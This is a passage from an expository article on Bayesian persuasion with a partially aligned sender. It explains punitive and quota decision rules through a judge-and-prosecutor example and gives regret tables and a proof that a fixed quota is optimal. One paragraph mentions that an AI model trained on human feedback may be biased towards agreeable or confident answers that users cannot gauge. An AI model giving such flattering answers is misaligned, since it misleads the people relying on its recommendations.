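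A prosecutor who dislikes convictions can lower the judge's payoff just as much as one who likes them. If b is below −1, she prefers to reveal nothing, because the judge then acquits everyone and she gets 0.7 instead of 1 + 0.3b. The judge's payoff is therefore 1 if |b| < 1 and 0.7 if |b| > 1.

The bias at which she changes her choice depends on her other options. Suppose she can only choose between no investigation, the forensic test and the search for camera footage. Her payoff is 0.84 + 0.28b from the test and 0.85 + 0.15b from the search, so she switches from the search, which the judge prefers, to the test once b exceeds 1/13. She can therefore switch at a bias that would be harmless if she could reveal everything, though the judge loses only 0.01.

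### The most the judge can get

The second-best payoff is the highest value of u*(π) over the feasible set, where u*(π) is the receiver's payoff from experiment π when he takes the best action after every signal. For the judge, it is 1 when the prosecutor can reveal everything and 0.85 when she can choose only among the three options above. It is called "second-best" because the first-best payoff would require full information, which the sender may be unable to supply.

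No decision rule can give the receiver more than he would get by responding optimally to the best feasible experiment, because the sender runs some feasible experiment whatever rule the receiver announces. Bergemann and colleagues show that two quite different rules achieve this payoff.

### The punitive rule

Under the punitive rule, also called "shoot-the-agent", the judge tells the prosecutor which experiment to run. If she runs it, he responds optimally to the result. If she runs anything else, he ignores the result and takes the action she is most biased against. For a prosecutor with a positive b, that action is acquittal.

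When every experiment is feasible, the judge demands full revelation. The sender gets 1 + 0.3b if she complies and 0.7 if she does not, so she complies however much she likes convictions. With the three-option menu, the judge demands the search instead. The sender then gets 0.85 + 0.15b if she complies and, again, 0.7 if she does not. The judge gets his second-best payoff in both cases.

The general proof compares the two parts of the sender's payoff. Write a*(μ) for the receiver's best action at posterior μ, ρ for the prior, and a_S for the action with the lowest bias. The sender prefers to comply if

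E[u(a*(μ), μ)] + E[B(a*(μ))] ≥ u(a_S, ρ) + B(a_S),

where the averages on the left are over the posteriors that the prescribed experiment produces. The first term on the left is at least as large as the first on the right, because a receiver who responds optimally to evidence cannot do worse than one who ignores it. The second term is at least as large because no action has a lower bias than a_S. So the inequality holds for every partially aligned sender.

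The judge need not threaten the prosecutor with the worst outcome he could impose. With b at 0.1, convicting everyone would leave her with 0.4, less than the 0.7 she gets when he acquits everyone, but the threat of acquitting everyone is enough to make her comply.

The argument requires the sender to share some of the receiver's aims. A saboteur who gets 1 for each wrong verdict and 0 for each right one would get 0 from full revelation, 0.3 from blanket acquittal and 0.7 from blanket conviction. She would therefore prefer either punishment to revealing the truth.

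If the judge has understood the situation correctly, he never has to carry out his threat, but the prosecutor must believe that he would. Gao and Luo use a similar threat in a model where a receiver commits before several senders choose their experiments.

### The quota rule

A quota fixes in advance how often the receiver takes each action. For the judge, it is the share of defendants he will convict. Many decision rules meet a given quota, including one that picks defendants at random. Bergemann and colleagues define a quota rule as the one among these that is best for the receiver, given the experiment the sender has chosen.

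With a conviction quota of 30 per cent, the judge starts with the defendants who have the most incriminating signal. If they make up more than 30 per cent of all defendants, he fills the quota from them by lottery. If they make up less, he convicts them all and fills the rest of the quota from the group with the next most incriminating signal.

After the forensic test, for example, he convicts the 28 defendants in every 100 who match, plus 2 of the 72 who do not. He is right about 75 per cent of the 28, 12.5 per cent of the 2, and 87.5 per cent of the 70 he acquits, which gives him 0.825. The table compares this result with those from the other experiments, all for a prosecutor with a bonus of b.

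| Experiment | Judge's payoff, myopic rule | Prosecutor's payoff, myopic rule | Judge's payoff, 30% quota | Prosecutor's payoff, 30% quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.580 | 0.580 + 0.3b |
| Classical signal | 0.70 | 0.70 + 0.60b | 0.700 | 0.700 + 0.3b |
| Footage search | 0.85 | 0.85 + 0.15b | 0.753 | 0.753 + 0.3b |
| Forensic test | 0.84 | 0.84 + 0.28b | 0.825 | 0.825 + 0.3b |
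| Full revelation | 1.00 | 1.00 + 0.30b | 1.000 | 1.000 + 0.3b |

Under the myopic rule, the conviction rate, which multiplies b, changes from row to row, so a prosecutor with a large enough b picks the experiment with the most convictions. Under the quota, the rate is always 0.3. She can influence only how many verdicts are just, so she reveals everything, whether b is 0.5, 2 or 1,000. When b is 2, she gets 1.6 under the quota, compared with 1.9 from using the classical signal on a myopic judge.

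The same argument works for any number of states and actions. Let q(a) be the quota for action a, and U(q, π) the receiver's payoff when he applies the quota rule to experiment π. The sender's expected payoff from π is

U(q, π) + Σ q(a)B(a).

The sum does not depend on π, because each action is taken with the same frequency under every experiment. The sender therefore chooses a feasible experiment that maximizes U(q, π), which is also the best one for the receiver under the quota.

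Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbyist is another example. She wants a policy between the socially best level ω and her industry's favourite ω*, and gives weight α to ω. Expanding her squared loss and dividing by α leaves three terms. The first is the politician's own payoff. The second is a penalty of (1 − α)/α times the squared distance between the policy and ω*, which is a bias of the required kind. The third depends only on ω, so it does not affect her choice. If the politician commits to choosing each policy level as often as that level is socially best, the expected penalty is the same whatever she does. She then commissions a fully revealing study for any α above zero, instead of only when α is above one half.

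### Choosing the quota when the feasible set is known

Alignment under a quota does not guarantee the second-best payoff, because the receiver's best experiment under a quota may not be his best without one. With the three-option menu, a judge without a quota prefers the search to the test, by 0.85 to 0.84. With a 30 per cent quota he prefers the test, by 0.825 to 0.753, so the prosecutor would run it. The search incriminates only 15 of every 100 defendants, and to meet the quota the judge would have to convict another 15 who are probably innocent.

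The right quota for each action is how often the receiver would take it if the sender ran the feasible experiment he likes best and he responded optimally. For the three-option menu, that means convicting 15 per cent of defendants. With this quota, he gets 0.85 from the search, 0.775 from the test and 0.64 from no investigation, so the prosecutor runs the search. When she can reveal everything, the right quota is 30 per cent, the share of defendants who are guilty.

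To see why this always works, call the receiver's favourite feasible experiment π* and the matching quota q*.

1. If the sender runs π*, the quota does not constrain the receiver, because his optimal response already meets it. He gets u*(π*), the second-best payoff.
2. If she runs another feasible experiment π, the quota can only hold him back, so he gets at most u*(π). That is no more than u*(π*), because π* is his favourite.
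3. Since her interests under a quota are the same as his, she runs π* or something equally good for him.

None of these steps uses the sender's bias, so the same quota gives the receiver his second-best payoff against every partially aligned sender with that feasible set.

The prosecutor in the classical model is a limiting case because she cares only about convictions. Once the judge has fixed the number of convictions, she is indifferent among all her experiments, so he has to rely on her to break the tie in his favour. If she cared even slightly about just verdicts, he would not need to rely on tie-breaking.

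### What the judge has to know

To use the punitive rule, the judge must know which experiment to demand and which verdict to threaten. The experiment depends on what the prosecutor can do, and the verdict depends on the direction of her bias. He needs to know whether b is positive or negative, but not how large it is. If the prosecutor dislikes convictions, he has to threaten to convict, because she may be glad of an acquittal.

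With two verdicts, the direction of the bias may be easy to guess. Guessing is harder for the chief executive, who could dismiss any number of people in a division. To threaten the manager, he needs to know which headcount she would like least, which depends on whether she wants a large division or a lean team. He can use a quota knowing only how many people he would dismiss under the best evaluation plan she could produce.

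To set the quota, the receiver needs to know only how often each action is taken under the best feasible experiment, not every experiment the sender could run. If the prosecutor can reveal everything, the quota is 30 per cent, whatever else she can do. But the judge still needs to know the right number, which depends on the prosecutor's abilities and falls to 15 per cent for the three-option menu.

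Both rules also require the receiver to see which experiment the sender ran. Under the punitive rule he uses this to decide whether to punish her, while under the quota rule he uses it only to work out what each signal means and whom to convict first.

### What quotas do in earlier models

Economists had studied quotas before, but mostly as a way to keep people truthful about information they already have. The best-known result is in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007). In one of its examples, two people must choose between two options, and each prefers one of them, either strongly or weakly. If they disagree, it would be best to side with the one who cares more, but asking them how much they care is useless because each would always claim to care a lot.

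Jackson and Sonnenschein suggest settling many such decisions together and limiting how often each person can report each preference. If the four possible preferences are equally likely, each person must report each one in exactly a quarter of the decisions. Anyone who exaggerates a weak preference must therefore understate a strong one elsewhere, and loses more than the exaggeration gains. The paper proves a general version for independent decisions, without payments. If the target rule is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other rule would make someone better off in expectation and nobody worse off, everyone's payoff approaches the target as the number of decisions grows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound in the definition of approximate truthfulness, but the theorem still holds with the looser bound.

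These budgets fix a number of people, so they work well only in large batches. Suppose a court had to convict exactly 30 of every 100 defendants. Even if every investigation revealed the truth, the court would reach between three and four wrong verdicts per batch on average, because the number of guilty people would vary around 30. In a batch of 10,000, the average error would fall below 0.4 per cent of verdicts. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, study this finite case. They derive a limit on the decision error under quotas that no other mechanism without payments can improve on, and measure how much it matters if the designer has misjudged the distribution of preferences. Bergemann and colleagues do not need large numbers, because their quota fixes a probability. The judge's chance of convicting is 30 per cent before the evidence comes in, so he can convict 34 people in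 a batch with 34 guilty ones.

In *Comparative Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007), nobody commits to anything. A professor recommends students to an employer. All student qualities from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and the employer hires anyone whose expected quality is above 0.6. The professor wants every student to get a job, but gains more when a better student does. If she praises only one student, the employer has no reason to believe her. If she ranks two, the employer infers expected qualities of 2/3 and 1/3 and hires the better one. The ranking is credible because she can raise one student only by lowering the other. With many students, the employer learns almost everything about their quality from a complete ranking. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, also by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, extends this logic to show that any expert who cares only about the decision-maker's actions can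 always make some credible comparative statement.

The professor can also use fixed proportions for her own benefit. With three students, a complete ranking gets only the best one hired. If she names the top two without saying which is better, their expected quality is 0.625 and both get jobs. In a very large class, she can get the top 80 per cent hired by putting them in a single group whose average quality is exactly the employer's cut-off, even though only 40 per cent of the class meet it individually. This group resembles the prosecutor's incriminating signal, which also includes as many weak cases as the receiver will accept. The employer would benefit instead if he set the proportion. If he could commit to hiring exactly 40 per cent of the class, the professor would want those places to go to the best students and would identify them for him.

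In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) gives that power to the decision-maker, whom he calls the principal. In his example, a school wants better students to get higher grades but does not know whether a teacher is too generous, too harsh or biased in some more complicated way. The school can impose a strict grading curve, so the teacher decides only who gets which grade. If she also prefers to give better students higher grades, she ranks them honestly, as the school would. Frankel calls this property aligned delegation and proves that when the teacher could have any preferences of this kind, a suitable curve gives the school the highest guaranteed payoff.

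A curve loses some information, because the teacher cannot report that a whole class is unusually good. In one of Frankel's examples, student quality is uniform between 0 and 1, and the school's loss is the square of the gap between grade and quality. With N students, the best curve gives the school (N − 1)/(N + 1) of what it could gain from the teacher's knowledge, which is 80 per cent for a class of nine.

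Frankel also finds cases where a looser rule does better. If the school knows that the teacher's only bias is to mark everyone up or down by the same amount, it can fix the class average and let her choose the individual grades. This rule would work badly with a teacher who prefers to give everyone the same grade.

The setting of *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) is the closest to the courtroom. The sender cannot commit to an experiment, but the receiver can see how often each message occurs. In the main example, a dealer has 30 good cars in every 100, and a buyer will pay the fixed price if a car is at least as likely to be good as bad. If the dealer could commit, she would pass all the good cars and 30 of the bad ones, just as the prosecutor does with defendants. But she would rather keep a good car than a bad one. After promising this test, she could fail every good car and pass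 60 bad ones, and the buyer would still see 60 passes. He anticipates this, so he doesn't trust a pass and buys nothing.

The prosecutor would not be tempted to swap a guilty defendant in the incriminated group for an innocent one in the cleared group. The swap would make two just verdicts unjust without changing the number of convictions, so her bias would cancel out, as it does under the judge's quota. A prosecutor who cares only about convictions would be indifferent to the swap, and Lin and Liu show that such a sender can credibly use any experiment as long as the frequency of her messages is public. Fixed frequencies can therefore make a sender truthful without benefiting the receiver, and the prosecutor keeps her 60 per cent conviction rate.

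In all of these models, the informed party already has the information or can tamper with the messages about it, and the fixed frequencies limit what she can gain by misreporting. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the sender has to report her results truthfully, and the receiver's quota affects her earlier choice of what to find out. If he knows her bias and her options, he could steer that choice equally well with a threat, so the case for a quota depends on his not knowing them. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a well-chosen quota minimises his worst-case regret when he knows neither.

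## What can go wrong when the receiver does not know the sender's aims or options?

So far the judge has obtained the best available investigation because he knew enough about the prosecutor to choose the right threat or quota. A judge who sees a different prosecutor every month may not know enough to do this. Bergemann and colleagues ask what rule he should announce when he knows neither her preferences nor which investigations she can run.

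### The senders he might face

The receiver still knows his own payoffs, shares a prior with the sender and sees which experiment she runs. He also knows that she is partially aligned with him, but he doesn't know her bias B, which could be any function of the action. In the courtroom, the prosecutor's bonus b for a conviction could be any number, positive or negative, so the judge has to allow for b = 1,000 as well as b = 0.

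He knows almost as little about her options. Bergemann and colleagues assume only that there is one experiment, the least informative, that everyone knows she can run. Her feasible set can be any collection that includes this minimum, as long as everything else in it is more informative than the minimum in Blackwell's sense. (The set must also be compact, a technical condition which ensures that it contains a best experiment.)

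If the law required the forensic test in every case, the test would be the minimum. The prosecutor might be able to add the search for camera footage, but she could not replace the test with the search. For the judge in the running example, the minimum is no investigation, so the condition rules nothing out: every experiment is at least as informative as none.

The receiver attaches no probabilities to the sender's possible biases and feasible sets, and treats every combination of the two as a sender he might face.

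The chief executive who is cutting staff does not know each division manager's aims or options. Bergemann and colleagues also give the example of someone who relies on an AI model for recommendations. Training on human feedback may have biased the model towards agreeable or confident answers, and the user does not know how strongly. The user also cannot easily tell which documents the model retrieved or which tools it used.

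### Measuring the cost of not knowing the sender

Without probabilities, the receiver cannot compare rules by their average payoff. Bergemann and colleagues concentrate on regret, though they also consider other criteria, such as the guaranteed payoff. If the receiver commits to rule α and faces a sender with payoff v and feasible set Π, his regret is

R(α, v, Π) = U*(Π) − U(α, v, Π).

The first term is the second-best payoff, which the receiver could have secured if he had known v and Π. The second is his payoff when this sender responds to his rule.

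Regret therefore counts only the payoff the judge loses by not knowing the prosecutor's aims or options, not what he loses by not knowing who is guilty. If the prosecutor cannot investigate, a judge who acquits everyone gets a payoff of 0.7 and has no regret, even though he frees 30 guilty people in every 100 defendants. If she could have revealed the truth, the same payoff leaves him with a regret of 0.3.

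The worst-case regret of a rule is its highest regret across all possible senders, and the receiver looks for the rule that minimizes it. Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, use the same criterion for a principal who chooses among projects that an agent proposes, without knowing what else the agent could have proposed.

### Decision loss and agency loss

Regret has two sources. The receiver may use the evidence badly because his rule stops him from taking the best action, and the sender may give him worse evidence than she could have. Let π* be the feasible experiment he would like best, π the one she actually runs, and U(α, π) his payoff from applying rule α to π. Bergemann and colleagues split his regret as follows:

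R = [u*(π*) − U(α, π*)] + [U(α, π*) − U(α, π)].

The first bracket is the decision loss, which is what the receiver would lose by using his rule even if the sender ran the experiment he likes best. The second is the agency loss, which is the additional loss when she runs a different experiment.

For example, suppose the prosecutor can choose between no investigation, the forensic test and the footage search, and the judge has a 30 per cent conviction quota. The judge's favourite experiment is the search, which is worth 0.85 to him if he responds freely but only 0.753 under the quota, so his decision loss is 0.097. The prosecutor instead runs the forensic test, which gives the judge 0.825 under the quota. The agency loss is therefore −0.072, and the judge's regret is 0.025.

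The agency loss is never positive under a quota rule, because the sender picks whatever is best for the receiver given the quota. The decision loss is always zero under the myopic rule, because the receiver takes the best action after every signal. Each rule leaves him exposed to the other loss. Min (2023), in *Screening for experiments*, finds a similar trade-off for a decision-maker who does not know which experiments an agent can run. When he cannot get both a good experiment and good decisions based on it, he must sacrifice the quality of one or the other.

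### Following the evidence wherever it leads

The worst case for the myopic rule, which seems the natural choice for a judge who knows nothing about the prosecutor, can occur when she has only two experiments, investigating nothing and revealing the whole truth. If b is below −1, she investigates nothing so that the judge will acquit everyone, and he gets 0.7 when he could have had 1.

The judge's regret of 0.3 is the entire value of full information. No sender can make it larger, because a myopic judge always gets at least the 0.7 he could get without evidence, and no judge can get more than 1. Bergemann and colleagues show that the same holds for any number of states and actions when the minimum experiment is no information. The worst sender likes the receiver's default action enough to keep him ignorant so that he will take it.

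A prosecutor who likes convictions would not do this, since a judge with no evidence convicts nobody. But if she can also use the classical signal and b is above 1, she prefers it to full revelation, and the judge again gets 0.7 instead of 1. The myopic rule is therefore vulnerable to strong biases in either direction.

The judge risks less when the prosecutor's bias, b, is weak. The prosecutor rejects the judge's favourite experiment only if the change in her bonuses makes up for the extra unjust verdicts. His loss is therefore at most the absolute value of b times the difference between the two experiments' conviction rates. If he knew that b lay between −0.1 and 0.1, he would never lose more than 0.1 under the myopic rule. In the robust problem, however, he cannot put any limit on b.

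A better guaranteed minimum also helps. If the law required the forensic test in every case, a myopic judge would always get at least 0.84, and his worst-case regret would fall to 0.16. That regret would arise if the prosecutor could reveal everything but ran only the test. The prosecutor would choose this only with a bias below −8, because full revelation raises the conviction rate only from 28 to 30 per cent.

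### Ignoring the evidence

At the other extreme, the judge could announce that he will acquit everyone. He then gets 0.7 whatever the prosecutor does, and his regret is largest, at 0.3, when she could have revealed the truth. His worst-case regret is no higher than that of a judge who weighs every piece of evidence correctly.

The two judges lose the same amount for different reasons. The myopic judge would use good evidence well but never receives it. The prosecutor has no reason to hold anything back from the judge who always acquits, since she cannot change his verdict, but he ignores what she finds. A judge who always convicts does much worse. His payoff is 0.3, the share of defendants who are guilty, so his regret can reach 0.7.

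### Threats that misfire

The punitive rule depends on knowing which experiment to demand and which verdict to threaten, and the judge can now be wrong about either.

Suppose the judge believes that the prosecutor dislikes convictions. He demands full revelation and threatens to convict everyone otherwise. But her best investigation gives the wrong answer for one in every 100 defendants, whether guilty or innocent. She cannot comply, so he convicts everyone and gets 0.3. If he had known her options, he would have asked for that investigation and got 0.99, so his regret is 0.69.

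The judge's regret rises towards 0.7 as the error rate of the prosecutor's best investigation shrinks towards zero, so his rule performs worst when she can almost do what he asks. If the error rate were exactly zero, she could comply, and his regret would drop to zero.

The judge could demand something more modest, such as the forensic test. More prosecutors might be able to run it, but he would still convict everyone when the prosecutor could not. And a prosecutor who dislikes convictions and could have revealed the whole truth would instead run the test to avoid that punishment, leaving the judge with a payoff of 0.84 instead of 1.

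The other mistake is to choose the wrong threat. Suppose the prosecutor can reveal everything but puts a weight b above 1 on convictions. If she complies, she gets 1 + 0.3b. If she investigates nothing, the judge carries out his threat to convict everyone, and she gets 0.3 + b. This is more than she gets by complying, so she investigates nothing, and the judge gets 0.3 when he could have had 1.

Threatening acquittal is safer because the judge loses less if he has to carry out the threat. He gets 0.7 if he carries it out and at least that much if the prosecutor complies, so his regret never exceeds 0.3. It reaches 0.3 if she can reveal everything and has a bias below −1, because she would then rather have the defendant acquitted regardless of guilt than reveal the truth.

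The next table splits the judge's regret into its two parts for each rule, in the cases where the rule does worst.

| Rule | What the prosecutor can run | Her bias | Decision loss | Agency loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Nothing, or full revelation | Below −1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Always acquit | Nothing, or full revelation | Any | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Always convict | Nothing, or full revelation | Any | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
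| Demand full revelation, threaten acquittal | Nothing, or full revelation | Below −1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Demand full revelation, threaten conviction | Nothing, or full revelation | Above 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Demand full revelation, threaten conviction | Nothing, or a nearly perfect test | Any | Nearly 0.7 | 0 | Nearly 0.7 |

Threats are much more reliable when the receiver knows that the sender can run the experiment he demands. In *Prior-Free Predictions for Persuasion* (Gao and Luo, 2023), the sender can run every experiment and the receiver knows her preferences, so he can demand full revelation without asking for something she cannot do. Gao and Luo look for rules that work under any prior. They find that such rules can achieve every pattern of actions across states if and only if the sender has the same least favourite action in every state. The receiver can then threaten to take that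 action, knowing that she will dislike it.

### If the judge is missing only one piece of information

If the judge knows which investigations the prosecutor can run, he does not need to know her bias, b. The quota that matches her best feasible investigation leaves him with no regret for any value of b.

Now suppose he knows her bias but not her options. If b is zero, he can follow the evidence, because she wants the same verdicts he does and will choose the best investigation she has. If her aims differ from his, she may gain by hiding what she can do. Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, study this problem when the receiver knows the sender's preferences and assigns probabilities to the feasible sets she might have. In their persuasion example, the sender cares only about getting approval, and each of her tests is equally accurate in both states.

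In the example, the judge's prior probability of guilt is 0.3, so a perfect test incriminates 30 per cent of defendants. A test that is right 70 per cent of the time incriminates 42 per cent, half of them innocent, and is only just accurate enough for the judge to act on. A prosecutor who could run the perfect test would therefore like the judge to think the weaker test is the best she has. If he punishes every prosecutor who brings the weaker test, he also punishes those who have nothing better, but if he accepts it from everyone, prosecutors with better tests have no reason to use them.

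A quota removes the effect of the bias, but the right quota depends on what the prosecutor can do. The following table gives the judge's regret under three quotas against three prosecutors, each of whom may have any bias.

| What the prosecutor can run | Acquit everyone | Convict 15% | Convict 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 0 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| No investigation, the footage search or the forensic test | 0.15 | 0 | 0.025 |
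| Any of these, or full revelation | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |

Each quota is right for only one of the three prosecutors. If the quota is too low, the judge has to acquit people whom good evidence has shown to be guilty, and if it is too high, he has to convict people without good evidence against them. He must announce a single quota before he knows which prosecutor he faces, so he cannot avoid regret altogether.

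With a 30 per cent quota, the receiver's worst-case regret is about 0.12, compared with 0.3 if he follows the evidence or ignores it. A quota of about 22.5 per cent is better still, and Bergemann and colleagues prove that no other kind of decision rule does better than the best quota.

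## Why does a fixed quota minimise worst-case regret?

With a conviction quota of about 22.5 per cent, the judge's regret never exceeds 0.09, whatever the prosecutor wants and whatever she can investigate. All of this regret is decision loss, while his regret under the myopic rule is all agency loss.

Theorem 1 in Bergemann and colleagues' paper shows that the receiver cannot do better than the best quota, which removes agency loss completely. When reducing one loss raises another, the best choice usually accepts some of each, and they note that one might therefore expect the optimal rule to lie somewhere between a strict quota and the myopic rule.

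### Why a compromise fails

Suppose the judge tosses a coin after the prosecutor has investigated. If it lands heads, he follows the evidence, and if it lands tails, he applies the 22.5 per cent quota. He then convicts 11.25 per cent of defendants when there is no evidence and 26.25 per cent when the truth is revealed. A prosecutor who could reveal everything, but whose bonus b for a conviction is below about −2, prefers the lower rate and investigates nothing. The judge gets 0.655 when he could have had 1, so his regret is 0.345. This is more than the 0.3 he risks under the myopic rule, and almost four times what he risks under the quota.

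A much smaller concession leads to nearly as large a loss. Suppose the prosecutor can order a DNA test that incriminates every guilty defendant and about 9.6 per cent of innocent ones. Out of 1,000 defendants, it incriminates 368, of whom 300 are guilty, and clears the other 632. The posterior probability of guilt is therefore about 0.816 for those incriminated and 0 for those cleared. If the judge could respond freely to the test, he would be right about 932 defendants, for a payoff of 0.932.

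The judge now keeps his 22.5 per cent quota in general but allows himself 22.6 per cent if the prosecutor runs the DNA test. The additional convictions are well founded, and they raise his payoff from the test by about 0.0006. But a prosecutor with b = −250 who can run either this test or nothing will run nothing. This lowers the conviction rate by 0.1 of a percentage point, which raises her payoff by 0.25, while the less accurate verdicts reduce it by only 0.233. The judge then gets 0.61 instead of the 0.932 that was available, so his regret is 0.32.

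If the judge departs from a fixed quota even slightly, so that his conviction rate depends on the experiment, agency loss can jump rather than grow gradually. However small the difference in conviction rates, some prosecutor cares enough about it to give up good evidence.

### Matching actions to evidence

This explains why small departures from the quota are dangerous. To show that no rule does better than a quota, Bergemann and colleagues first need to know how the receiver's payoff under a quota changes with the quota and the experiment.

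For 1,000 defendants who take the DNA test, a judge with a 22.5 per cent quota does best with the following verdicts.

| Signal | Convict | Acquit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating (posterior 0.816) | 225 | 143 | 368 |
| Clearing (posterior 0) | 0 | 632 | 632 |
| Total | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

The experiment determines the row totals, and the quota determines the column totals. The judge chooses only the four numbers inside the table. His payoff is 0.842, which is 0.09 less than if he could convict everyone the test incriminates.

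In general, the receiver chooses F(μ, a), the probability that his posterior is μ and he takes action a. His payoff under quota q and experiment π is

U(q, π) = max Σ F(μ, a)u(a, μ),

where the sum runs over all posteriors and actions, and the maximum is over every F that satisfies two conditions:

- for each posterior μ, the probabilities F(μ, a) add up to the probability of μ under π;
- for each action a, they add up to q(a).

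Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem. In the standard version, several mines each produce a fixed amount of ore, several factories each need a fixed amount, and the task is to find the cheapest way to ship the ore from the mines to the factories. Here the posteriors correspond to the mines and the actions to the factories. With two verdicts the solution is simple, because the judge convicts the defendants most likely to be guilty first. A chief executive choosing among many possible headcounts may have no obvious order to follow, but the theory of optimal transport guarantees that a best plan exists.

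The formulation also shows that averaging two quotas never hurts. If the judge used his best plan for a 20 per cent quota half the time and his best plan for a 30 per cent quota the other half, he would convict 25 per cent of defendants overall. His best plan for a 25 per cent quota must be at least as good as this mixture. U(q, π) is therefore concave in q, and the regret from a quota at a single experiment,

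R(q, π) = u*(π) − U(q, π),

is convex in q.

Payoffs under a quota are also continuous, so small changes in the quota or the experiment have small effects. Suppose a laboratory recalibrates a test and the probability of guilt after each result moves by 0.01 on average. The judge can keep the same verdict for each result, which still meets the quota, and his payoff falls by at most 0.01. Bergemann and colleagues measure how far apart two experiments are by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift in posteriors that turns one into the other. They show that the payoff changes by at most a constant multiple of this distance. Continuity ensures that every quota has at least one worst-case experiment and that a best quota exists.

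Finally, a more informative experiment is never worse for the receiver under a given quota. He can add noise to its signal until it is only as informative as the signal from the other experiment, then act as he would have with that one. He would take each action with the same frequency and get the same payoff, so his best plan must do at least as well. The proof depends on this property, called Blackwell monotonicity.

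### When no other quota improves on every worst case

We can find a quota's worst case by looking at one experiment at a time. Suppose the receiver's favourite feasible experiment is π. Under quota q, the sender runs either π or something that gives him at least as much, so his regret is at most R(q, π). His regret equals R(q, π) if she can run only π and the minimum experiment, because π is more informative than the minimum and she will not choose the minimum to his disadvantage. The quota's worst-case regret is therefore the highest R(q, π) over all the experiments he thinks possible.

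A quota can have more than one worst case. In the courtroom, where the minimum experiment is no investigation, the best quota has two worst cases, no investigation and the DNA test. The next table gives the judge's regret in each case for three quotas.

| Quota | Prosecutor can run nothing | Prosecutor can also run the DNA test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.080 | 0.106 |
| 22.5% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 25% | 0.100 | 0.074 |

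If the judge lowers the quota from 22.5 per cent, he convicts fewer people without evidence, but he has to acquit more of those whom the DNA test incriminates. If he raises it, the reverse happens. No change reduces his regret in both cases.

Lemma 3 in the paper by Bergemann and colleagues turns this into a general test. A quota is the best one if and only if no other single quota has lower regret in all of the first quota's worst cases.

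A quota q minimises worst-case regret exactly when no other quota has lower regret at every one of q's worst cases. If another quota has lower worst-case regret than q, it must have lower regret than q at each of those cases. Conversely, suppose that a quota q′ has lower regret than q at all of q's worst cases, and consider a mixture that puts a small weight on q′ and the rest on q. By convexity, the mixture has lower regret than q at the worst cases, and by continuity the same is true of experiments close to them. At all other experiments, q's regret is below its maximum by at least some fixed amount, so the mixture's regret also stays below that maximum if the weight on q′ is small enough. The mixture therefore has lower worst-case regret than q, so q was not optimal.

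A 25 per cent quota fails this test. Regret is highest, at 0.10, only when there is no investigation, and any lower quota reduces regret in that case.

### The proof of Theorem 1

The lemma compares quotas only with one another, whereas the theorem compares the best quota with every rule in which the receiver's action may depend on the experiment and the posterior, including rules with lotteries or threats.

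Let q̂ be the best quota, and suppose some rule α has strictly lower worst-case regret. Let π₀ be the minimum experiment, and let q₀ be the frequencies of each action under α when the sender runs π₀. An adversary who wants the receiver to regret choosing α can proceed as follows.

1. The adversary treats q₀ as if it were a quota. By Lemma 3, it cannot do better than q̂ at every worst case of q̂. There is therefore a worst-case experiment π₁ at which it does no better, so U(q₀, π₁) ≤ U(q̂, π₁).
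2. The adversary picks a sender who can run only π₀ and π₁. Since π₁ is at least as informative, the receiver's second-best payoff is u*(π₁).
3. If α leads to the same frequencies q₀ after both experiments, the adversary can give the sender any bias. If she runs π₁, the receiver gets at most U(q₀, π₁), because no rule with these frequencies can do better than the best matching. By step 1, this is no more than U(q̂, π₁).
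4. If α leads to different frequencies q₁ after π₁, the adversary gives the sender the bias B(a) = λ[q₀(a) − q₁(a)]. This favours the actions that are more common after π₀. Her expected bias is then higher under π₀ than under π₁ by λΣ[q₀(a) − q₁(a)]², which grows without limit as λ rises. The part of her payoff that she shares with the receiver can differ between the two experiments by only a limited amount, at most 1 in the courtroom. For a large enough λ, she runs π₀.
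5. Whenever she runs π₀, the receiver's payoff satisfies U(α, π₀) ≤ U(q₀, π₀) ≤ U(q₀, π₁) ≤ U(q̂, π₁).

The first inequality in step 5 holds because a quota rule matches actions to signals as well as possible, given their frequencies. The second follows from Blackwell monotonicity, and the third from step 1. So whichever experiment the sender runs, the receiver gets at most U(q̂, π₁), and his regret is at least u*(π₁) − U(q̂, π₁). This lower bound equals the worst-case regret of the best quota, so α's worst-case regret cannot be lower.

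The bias in step 4 works for any number of actions. Suppose a judge with three verdicts acquits everyone if there is no evidence. After a test, he acquits 60 per cent, gives 30 per cent a light sentence and 10 per cent a heavy one. The adversary chooses a bias of 0.4λ for an acquittal, −0.3λ for a light sentence and −0.1λ for a heavy one. The expected bias is 0.4λ without the test and 0.14λ with it, so if λ is large enough, the prosecutor withholds the test.

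In the original courtroom, a judge could acquit everyone when there is no investigation and convict everyone whom the DNA test incriminates. He takes the best action in both cases, so he has no regret if the prosecutor can run only one of these experiments. But if she can choose between them, she gets 0.932 + 0.368b from the test and 0.7 from investigating nothing. She skips the test if b is below about −0.63, and the judge's regret is then 0.932 − 0.7 = 0.232.

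For this judge the frequency q₀ is zero, and the payoffs in step 5 are 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.842. The first three are equal because a judge who acquits everyone is right 70 per cent of the time with or without the test. The proof shows that his regret is at least 0.932 − 0.842 = 0.09, but it is much higher.

Another judge might avoid this trap by convicting more people when there is no investigation. But if he convicts more than about 22.5 per cent of them, the adversary can send him a prosecutor who cannot investigate. The judge's regret is then 0.4 times his conviction rate, which is above 0.09.

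Blackwell monotonicity prevents the receiver from gaining when the sender withholds π₁, which is why Bergemann and colleagues assume that every other feasible experiment is more informative than the minimum. Step 4 depends on the bias b having no upper limit. If the judge could bound b tightly enough, he would prefer the myopic rule to the quota.

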